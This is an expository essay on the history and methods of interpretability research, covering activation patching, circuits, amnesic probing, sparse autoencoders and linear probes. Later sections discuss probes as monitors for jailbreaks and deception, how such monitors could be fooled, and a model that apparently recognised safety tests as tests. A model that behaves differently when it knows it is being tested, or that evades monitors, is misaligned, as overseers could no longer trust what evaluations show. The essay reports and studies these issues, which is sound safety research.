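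They ran the neuron experiments on 2,873 sentences about professions. For attention heads, they used sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) has 144 heads, and swapping ten of them had as large an effect as swapping all 144. The first six came from two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect, which is probably part of the reason ten heads could match the full set.

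### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used swaps to test a prediction about what a component stores. Each test example was a pair of sentences that differed in one word. "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants and "not" reverses the direction of the inference. A short algorithm solves every such example. It stores the relation between the two words, reverses it if the sentence contains "not", and outputs the result.

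BERT solved these examples after extra training, but it might not have followed the algorithm. If it did, some vector inside it would store the relation between the words. Replacing that vector with the corresponding vector from another example should then reverse BERT's answer when the two relations differ and leave the answer unchanged when they are the same. Geiger and his co-authors called this swap an interchange intervention.

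They sampled 36 places in the network, picked the most promising one and made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair among their 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. The largest group had 98 examples, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below one in a hundred million. But 98 examples are less than 4% of the data, so the word "partially" in the title is accurate. Larger groups may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one place thoroughly.

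A year later Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into a general method. The researcher writes down an algorithm, guesses which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and checks whether matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have the same effect on their outputs. In their introductory example, a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the hypothesis is that it first adds *x* and *y*, stores the sum at some location, and then adds *z*. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

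Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained on a harder inference task, a BERT model with 88% accuracy and an LSTM with 46%. Swaps in BERT agreed with a tree-shaped logical algorithm on much larger sets of examples than swaps in the LSTM did. They also trained probes on the same BERT model. For one of the algorithm's variables, the probes succeeded at nearly every location, and correcting for selectivity made little difference, while the swaps succeeded at only a few. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later set out a full mathematical theory centred on interchange interventions, and its subtitle describes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

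### Removing a property from BERT

Amnesic probing measures both how accurately a probe can read a property and whether the model uses that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's last layer, then removed the directions the probe relied on from the activations. They repeated this on the altered activations with new probes until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the final activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

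Deleting parts of an activation can do damage whatever the deleted parts contain. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of directions at random. In the results below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
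|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The rows for part of speech are good evidence that BERT uses this information to predict words, since removing it hurt predictions far more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries are like the unused tense unit in the toy network. Probes could read them with over 80% accuracy, while always guessing the more common label would score less than 60%, but removing them did not hurt predictions. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggested.

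The evidence on dependencies is weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions left only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second test, Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its original training. Word accuracy was then 4.67% whether they removed the dependency information or random directions. By their own criterion, this result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

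They found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the harm done by removing it. They tested only six properties, too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later proposed two other ways to remove a property.

### Who gets the credit for patching

In early 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of patching they called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, is often known as ROME, after the fact-editing method it introduced. It came from universities, and one of its four authors, Belinkov, had also worked on the gender-bias study.

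Causal tracing takes three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one internal activation to its value from the first run. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more important that activation is to the prediction.

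Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came through the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and less came through attention. Meng and colleagues then tested their account a second way, by editing the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Unlike restoring an activation, this edit lasted beyond a single run.

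Nanda's glossary credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and his co-authors had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Meng and colleagues did not claim to have invented it, and they credited Vig and colleagues for the mediation analysis. Someone who learned the history from the glossary would date the technique about two years too late and would not know that it came from NLP researchers trying to go beyond probing.

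### The indirect object identification circuit

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, the task in one of the safety community's best-known causal studies. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, and one was also at Berkeley. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

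Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. An attention head can affect the answer directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching measures both effects together. To separate them, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route. They described it as a generalisation of the mediation analysis by Vig and colleagues. They took the replacement activations from sentences that had the same grammar but used three unrelated names and had no obvious answer.

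Wang and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest direct effect on the right answer attend to "Mary" and copy it. They called these heads name movers. They then asked why the name movers don't copy "John", and traced this to four earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition, including induction heads. The final circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

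The researchers disabled all the name movers to check that they had found everything. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over their role. Patching one head at a time would have missed these backup heads, and finding them led the researchers to set three tests for a circuit.

The first test, faithfulness, requires the circuit alone to do the task about as well as the whole model. With the other heads disabled, the circuit's 26 heads reached 87% of the full logit difference. The second test, completeness, requires performance to fall equally in the circuit and the full model when researchers disable the same heads in both. The circuit passed when they chose heads at random or disabled a whole group. But when they searched for the worst combinations, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the model's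 full logit difference. The third test, minimality, requires every head to make a difference, and each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored slightly closer to the full model on faithfulness, but did worse on the easier completeness tests. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour well while leaving out much of how the model produces it. The mechanism also involved more than the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all but the first.

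*Interpretability in the Wild* used its circuit for indirect object identification to predict a mistake by GPT-2 small. The model detects which name appears twice and picks the other, so the researchers added a sentence that repeated the right name as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because the answer is a single token and easy to score.

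In December 2022, researchers at Redwood published causal scrubbing, which tests an entire explanation at once. The researcher states what information each part of the network carries and which parts do not matter. For example, if a head signals only the position of the repeated name, replacing its activation with one from any other sentence with the repeated name in that position should not affect performance. The method makes all such replacements together, using activations from randomly chosen inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the model's performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

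### What was new in 2022

| First public | Study | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Giulianelli and colleagues | An LSTM's state after the subject, guided by a probe |
| November 2018 | Bau and colleagues | Single neurons in translation systems |
| April 2020 | Vig and colleagues | Neurons and attention heads in GPT-2, with values from a second input |
| April 2020 | Geiger and colleagues | Vectors in BERT, to test an algorithm |
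| June 2020 | Elazar and colleagues | All linear traces of a property in a layer of BERT |
| June 2021 | Geiger and colleagues | Vectors in BERT and an LSTM, as a general method |
| February 2022 | Meng and colleagues | Activations, then weights, in GPT-2 XL |
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Chosen routes between heads in GPT-2 small |
| December 2022 | Redwood's causal scrubbing | Every activation that an explanation treats as replaceable |

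NLP researchers had already used each basic operation in Redwood's work. They had disabled components, swapped activations between inputs and checked the results against a proposed algorithm. Wang and colleagues cite Vig's gender-bias study and the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, so they knew of that literature.

The scale and detail of Wang and colleagues' explanation were new. Vig and colleagues had found heads that carry gender bias but had not traced how each head passes information to the next. Geiger and colleagues had started from an algorithm and looked for matching places in the network, testing one intermediate variable at a time. Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour, traced it through several groups of heads, and reported a test that their own circuit failed. Causal scrubbing went further than the earlier swaps by testing all parts of an explanation together.

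Some of the NLP experiments located causes but did not explain mechanisms. Amnesic probing, for example, shows that BERT relies on part-of-speech information but not how BERT uses it. Someone could defend the correlation complaint on these grounds, but the same standard would exclude much of mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a recent proposal to reserve that label for complete causal accounts from input to output. Most early work by the safety community, including the work on induction heads, would not qualify.

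### How common the experiments were

These studies disprove the claim that academic NLP analysis was only correlational, but they don't show what the typical paper did. Saphra and Wiegreffe write, without giving figures, that many studies of individual neurons used interventions to check their findings, though few proposed methods that were causal by design. In 2020 Vig and colleagues wrote that NLP researchers had "very recently begun" to explore causal approaches. A year later Geiger and colleagues knew of only two other general methods based on internal interventions, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Elazar and colleagues, along with a few experiments on particular tasks.

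These remarks suggest that interventions were still a minority practice in 2021, but none of these researchers counted papers. The claim that a typical NLP analysis paper between 2018 and 2022 stopped at correlation is therefore plausible but based on impressions. Some of them were also introducing new intervention methods, which gave them a reason to stress how rare such methods were.

The labels "mechanistic" and "causal" do not divide the two communities neatly either. Mueller and colleagues, whose group includes Belinkov and a researcher at Anthropic, call a study mechanistic if it tries to understand a model through its internal parts, and causal if it intervenes on the model's inputs or internal representations. All the experiments in the table are both. LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input, is causal but not mechanistic. Sparse autoencoders, now a standard tool of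 mechanistic interpretability, rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. By these definitions, they are mechanistic but correlational.

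## Safety researchers' own use of correlational methods

In March 2023 Nanda warned that a probe does not necessarily show what a model uses. His team at Google DeepMind then spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which have the same weakness, and by 2025 he was recommending probes.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply read a model's concepts off its neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes in an activation vector *h*, turns it into a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *h* from that list:

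$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. Each number in *f* is a feature, and each feature has a direction, the vector that it adds to the rebuilt activation. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises active features. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. To label a feature, they look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to do so, and write a short description such as "mentions of living rooms".

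The formula leaves out the model's output. This matters for the film-review network, which stores both sentiment and tense but uses only sentiment. Suppose an autoencoder for it has four features, with directions of length one. If it used separate features for sentiment and tense, two would be active on every review, for a penalty of 2λ. If it gave each kind of review its own feature, only one would be active, with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The researcher would find a clear feature for "favourable, past tense" that always goes with a positive verdict, although tense has no effect on the network's output.

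For this reason, Mueller and colleagues class autoencoders as correlational. They attribute the popularity of autoencoders to the fact that, unlike probes, they don't require the researcher to guess in advance which concepts a model contains. But researchers still have to suppress or amplify a feature and measure the output to learn whether the model uses it. Many have done so, including Templeton and colleagues, who amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024.

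Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often report associations in causal language. Their examples include papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sort evidence into three levels: association, intervention, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened on a particular input. They place autoencoder features at the level of association, even when the features have convincing labels, because a label only predicts when its feature will be active. Aaron Mueller worked on both this paper and the survey, so the two are not independent judgements.

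### When an intervention misleads

Safety researchers have also shown that an intervention can mislead. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's entire output. To find where a model stores one piece of information, a researcher may instead change the activation along a single direction. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains this direction until the patch changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

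Their toy network copies a number *x* from input to output. Its three hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 1*h*₃, which equals *x*. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, because its weight is zero. Since *h*₂ is always zero despite its nonzero weight, only *h*₃ carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing *h*₃ would have given the same output, but this patch leaves *h*₃ unchanged. The difference between the two inputs along *h*₁ has instead changed *h*₂, which stays at zero on every real input.

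Transformers have many directions that could contribute to this effect. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no influence on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the task about Mary and John by training a direction to carry the order of the names. They did this once inside an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it reverses.

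| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, minus the part the layer's output ignores | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference. Removing the part of that direction that has no effect on the layer's output eliminated most of the patching effect. A similar check on a direction in the residual stream left the effect at 127.5%, and Makelov and colleagues counted that direction as a success.

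Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the check to the toy network and found that even *h*₃, the unit that carries the signal, fails it. When the part of its direction that the output ignores is removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction in the MLP layer also changed only 4.2% of answers, which they took to mean that the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so three with effects of this size would together change it.

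The reply weakens the check more than the finding. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the roles in the toy network are artificial, since rotating its axes swaps them. The two sides nearly agree on the practical question, because neither thinks the 46.7% shows that the MLP layer passes information about the names' positions to the rest of the model.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) have since given a more general explanation of why patching part of an activation can seem to have a larger effect than patching all of it. If a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and a search that rewards larger effects will select such a part. On one sentiment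 task, they trained directions in the last state before the output of six small models. These directions moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input.

By the same arithmetic, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer offset the effect of the learned direction by about 55 percentage points. The successful direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%), but this excess is not evidence that it isolates the order of the names more cleanly, so a causal experiment still needs a baseline, just as a probe does.

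### The return to probes

"I have become a big convert to probes," Nanda told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025. He called them simple and boring, and said they work. By then he had worked on two comparisons between ordinary probes and probes on autoencoder features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page. They trained ordinary probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and autoencoder probes on only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. If those features matched real concepts, they should have helped most under difficult conditions, so the researchers tested the probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples unlike the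 training ones.

The features did not help on average under any of these conditions. Autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoders, using features pooled across all the words of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features this way, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave ordinary probes a good pooling method too. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team called its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier.

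Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to safety, recognising harmful requests. Some requests came with jailbreaks, text written to get round a model's refusals. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

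The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder scored less than 0.001 lower than the ordinary probe on the training prompts and about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar ones.

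Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. They had learned from one autoencoder feature that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed such accidental cues before training, which also helped the ordinary probe. They thought that they could have found the cues by other means, as Kantamneni and colleagues had. The comparison and negative results from other groups persuaded Smith's team to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

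Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the survey by Mueller and colleagues, disputed what the comparison had tested in a published exchange about it. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier. He also questioned whether the winning method counted as interpretability. He would call a probe a "non-interp baseline" if it only sorts inputs and nobody uses the direction it has found.

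### What a monitor needs

A monitor has to run whenever the model does, so it has to be cheap. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a monitor which doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's main model, would double the company's budget for Gemini. A linear probe adds almost nothing to that cost, because the model has already computed the activations. He also cited work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic, in which probes on frontier models detected requests for help with biological weapons and cybercrime. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research tried both kinds of probe on deceptive behaviour and that the ordinary ones did better there too.

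A monitor only has to sort inputs, so prediction alone can be enough. For detecting jailbreaks, it may even help to use a signal that the model doesn't act on. Nanda explained that a jailbroken model will often assist with a harmful request even though its activations still indicate that the request is harmful. The jailbreak has stopped that information from triggering a refusal. A researcher who kept only the information driving the model's answer might have discarded the useful signal.

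A claim about mechanism requires evidence from an intervention, and even that may not be enough. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If changing a layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. But it may not be the mechanism behind refusal, and the result might not hold for a new jailbreak.

A monitor fails when the correlation it relies on no longer holds. A probe trained on the uncleaned DeepMind data could have learned that a prompt with a question mark is harmless. It would have scored well on more data from the same sources but might have missed a dangerous request phrased as a question. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a failure in an autoencoder feature for living rooms. The feature scored 0.99 at identifying English sentences that mention a living room, but only 0.64 when they translated the sentences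 into French. It did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room".

Attackers cause such shifts on purpose. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that people had so far had little opportunity to attack probe-based monitors. The 0.999 therefore measures how well a probe generalizes to jailbreaks designed to get past the model's refusals, rather than how well it resists someone who knows about the probe and is trying to fool it. Monitoring for deception is also difficult because a probe needs labelled examples, and when a model gives a false answer, researchers often cannot tell whether it was lying or mistaken.

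### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from attempts at near-complete reverse-engineering. Nanda published two posts on the change and discussed it the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts from something that would make advanced AI safer, such as keeping a model from noticing that it is being tested. It then picks a related task that is measurable on today's models and judges its methods by their results on that task. Members may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a measurable task to check whether they have found anything.

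Nanda's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt that described a test with those on a prompt that described a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test. This intervention was causal but crude, and it didn't require knowing how the model recognised a test. Nanda contrasted it with ambitious reverse-engineering, which he said had been useless for this purpose.

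He still thought autoencoders were useful for finding explanations that nobody had considered. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, autoencoders performed worse than probes and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

The meaning of "mechanistic" has broadened along with these aims. In a one-line definition for 80,000 Hours, Nanda described mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand it, which covers probing. The older goal of recovering a model's algorithms is now often called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

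People who still favour the ambitious goal want a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. If researchers understood 90% of the model, the other 10% could still involve deception, so they would need an account that left out nothing important. Marks calls this plan "enumerative safety" and suspects that it is why many people, perhaps most, were excited about autoencoders. The negative results don't refute the plan, since they concern one tool, and Smith and colleagues admit they find it very hard to tell that tool's fixable faults from its fundamental ones. Nanda agrees that partial understanding cannot provide a guarantee, but he doesn't expect any other method to provide one. Marks doubts that exhaustive understanding would be worth much more than rough understanding.

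Joshi and colleagues object to the pragmatic approach on different grounds and do not demand complete reverse-engineering. They argue that success on a stand-in task does not by itself show that a method will work elsewhere. To make that judgment possible, researchers should state exactly what they changed and measured, and under what assumptions the result should carry over. The failure in French supports their argument, because a feature that seemed to represent a concept turned out to track an English phrase.

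### A narrower complaint, unevenly applied

Nanda's 2023 warning about probes is consistent with his 2025 enthusiasm for them, because a probe used as a monitor doesn't have to show what information a model uses. The criticism still applies to using probes as evidence of mechanism, which is how Belinkov had framed it in 2021.

Safety researchers did not always hold autoencoders to that standard. Nanda recalled in his talk that for much of 2024 his team tried to improve how well autoencoders reconstructed activations in an interpretable way, without learning much about whether the technique was useful. A good reconstruction is no better evidence that a model uses a feature than an accurate probe is. Nobody seems to have counted how often autoencoder papers or probing papers overreached, so it is unknown which did so more often. Safety researchers helped publish the corrections to the autoencoder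 work, much as NLP researchers had done for probes.

The label "mechanistic interpretability" is harder to defend. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes "significantly predate mech interp", but by the definition he gave in the same interview, the work of NLP researchers who trained probes to understand language models in the 2010s already counted as mechanistic interpretability.

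## Whether metrics or close observation should count as rigour

Olah and Jermyn, two researchers at Anthropic, argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, 8 March 2024) that interpretability is too young to rely on metrics as established sciences do, and that close observation can be just as rigorous. They warned against pursuing a metric, which Nanda's team did with autoencoders for much of 2024. The essay criticises a habit in some machine-learning papers, not a particular conference, but it also supports the complaint that reviewers prefer benchmark gains to understanding.

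### Why a young science might distrust its numbers

Olah and Jermyn pointed out that biologists discovered cells by looking, many decades before cancer researchers had a use for counting white blood cells. They thought interpretability was still at the looking stage, since researchers do not even agree on whether a model is made up of features. But most interpretability researchers trained in established fields with trusted measures, and they may bring habits that don't suit a new field.

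A single number also discards most of the data behind it. Physicists can accept this loss because they usually have only a few hypotheses to choose between. They can design a gravitational-wave experiment so that general relativity and a rival theory predict different values. In a new field, nobody knows which hypotheses to consider, and researchers are unlikely to think of them by looking at one number. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy would never have thought of nuclear reactions.

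Careful measurement doesn't help if the metric tracks the wrong property, and error bars show only how much a result varies. Olah and Jermyn borrowed the term "Cargo-Cult Science" from an essay by the physicist Richard Feynman to describe papers that define a metric, assume it captures some property and then measure it very precisely. They blamed convenience, because a line plot needs a single number for each point, and culture, because researchers who present data in a familiar format are safe from being accused of not doing science.

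The point about unvalidated metrics is the hardest to dispute. Probe accuracy is an example when researchers take it as evidence of what a model uses. The point about discarded data is weaker, because observers discard data too. A researcher who reads the ten sentences that most strongly activate a neuron ignores the rest. Olah and Jermyn wanted to keep measurement, but to give qualitative results equal standing and develop new metrics from them.

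### Anscombe's quartet and the tanh penalty

To show what summary numbers can hide, the essay uses Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven points, and all four have almost exactly the same statistics:

| Statistic | Value in all four data sets |
|---|---|
| Mean of *x* | 9.0 |
| Mean of *y* | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of *x* | 3.32 |
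| Standard deviation of *y* | 2.03 |
| Correlation | 0.82 |
| Best-fitting line | *y* = 3.0 + 0.5*x* |

The four datasets look obviously different on a plot. One is a loose cloud around the line and another is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a straight line and one sits far above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same *x* and a single distant point determines the slope. A plot can show all eleven points in a dataset, but nobody can look at millions of activations with thousands of dimensions each, so someone has to choose what to look at.

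The other example came from the team's own work on autoencoders, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had described a month earlier. The usual penalty on active features grows in proportion to their values, so it also shrinks strong activations that ought to stay large. The team tried a penalty that levels off, where *x* is a feature's value and *A* and *B* are constants:

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

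If both constants are 1, raising an activation from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.1 to either penalty. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds 1 to the usual penalty but only 0.004 to the new one, so training with the new penalty does little to shrink strong activations.

The new autoencoders gave a better trade-off, often by a wide margin, between two standard measures: the number of features active at once, and how much of the model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them "much harder to interpret". They traced this to features that were active too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time. They adjusted the constants and the design but could not fix the problem, and they put the idea aside.

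Olah and Jermyn said that inspection caught a failure the metrics had missed. The researchers then found the cause through measurement, by checking how often each feature was active. The failure also concerned one design, not the tanh penalty in general. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a recipe for training autoencoders that uses a tanh penalty again, with features that stay at zero below a learned threshold.

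The team still relied on summary numbers after the essay. A month later, in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues studied how best to use computing power to train autoencoders. They judged the results by the training loss, which they called "a useful proxy", though they admitted that they had no "gold-standard method" for assessing quality. Reading features is impractical when comparing many training runs.

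### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn conceded that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. As a safeguard, they proposed looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that can only come from the object under study. The pattern must be too elaborate to be chance, and the researcher must be able to rule out the instrument and every other source. They compared this to a significance test, although here the researcher asks whether noise could have produced a pattern that nobody predicted, rather than checking a prediction made in advance.

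Safety researchers who defend close observation as rigorous take Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope as their model case. A flawed lens can produce flares and distortions, but not such detailed and regular compartments. Their example from neural networks is the weights between the curve detectors that Olah's group had studied in an image classifier. When drawn as pictures, these weights form a pattern too complex to be noise, even if people disagree about what it means. The pattern also cannot have come from a particular input image, because the weights are the same for every image.

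A sceptic might object that researchers can pick their most striking examples. Olah and Jermyn answered that Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them. This is a good answer for claims that something exists, but not for claims about how common it is. The curve detectors show that people can understand some parts of one network, but not how much of it. The essay's historical examples are all observations that held up, so they don't show how often a striking observation misleads.

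### Striking patterns with the wrong source

Saliency maps are a case where striking pictures did mislead. The simplest kind shows how much the score for a class, *S*, would change if each pixel of the image *x* changed slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Guided Backprop, a popular variant, removes negative values while working back through the network, and its maps outline the object cleanly.

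In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The plain gradient maps changed, but those from Guided Backprop did not, even when the whole network was random. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained network.

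Metrics sometimes revealed problems that were hard to see by eye. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, as long as they kept the plus and minus signs of the values. When they ignored the signs, the maps still scored as similar, so a different choice of metric would have hidden the problem.

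Olah and Jermyn themselves wrote that some saliency maps mostly reflect the structure of the original image, and that a pattern produced by a network and an input together might come from either one. The researcher then needs another argument or experiment before attributing the pattern to the network.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that text can mislead in the same way. Looking for neurons with a clear meaning, they ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT. The questions that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a coat or a case. A researcher with only one of these data sets would have had a convincing but wrong account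 of the neuron.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in the model's activations, even though such a direction has no special role in the network. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the data sets.

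Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two main explanations: each data set covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common. The annotators also contributed, because they differed in how readily they saw patterns: some found one in little more than half of their sets, while one averaged 1.6 patterns per set. Some directions did keep a consistent meaning. For a small share of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased, and this held in all four data sets.

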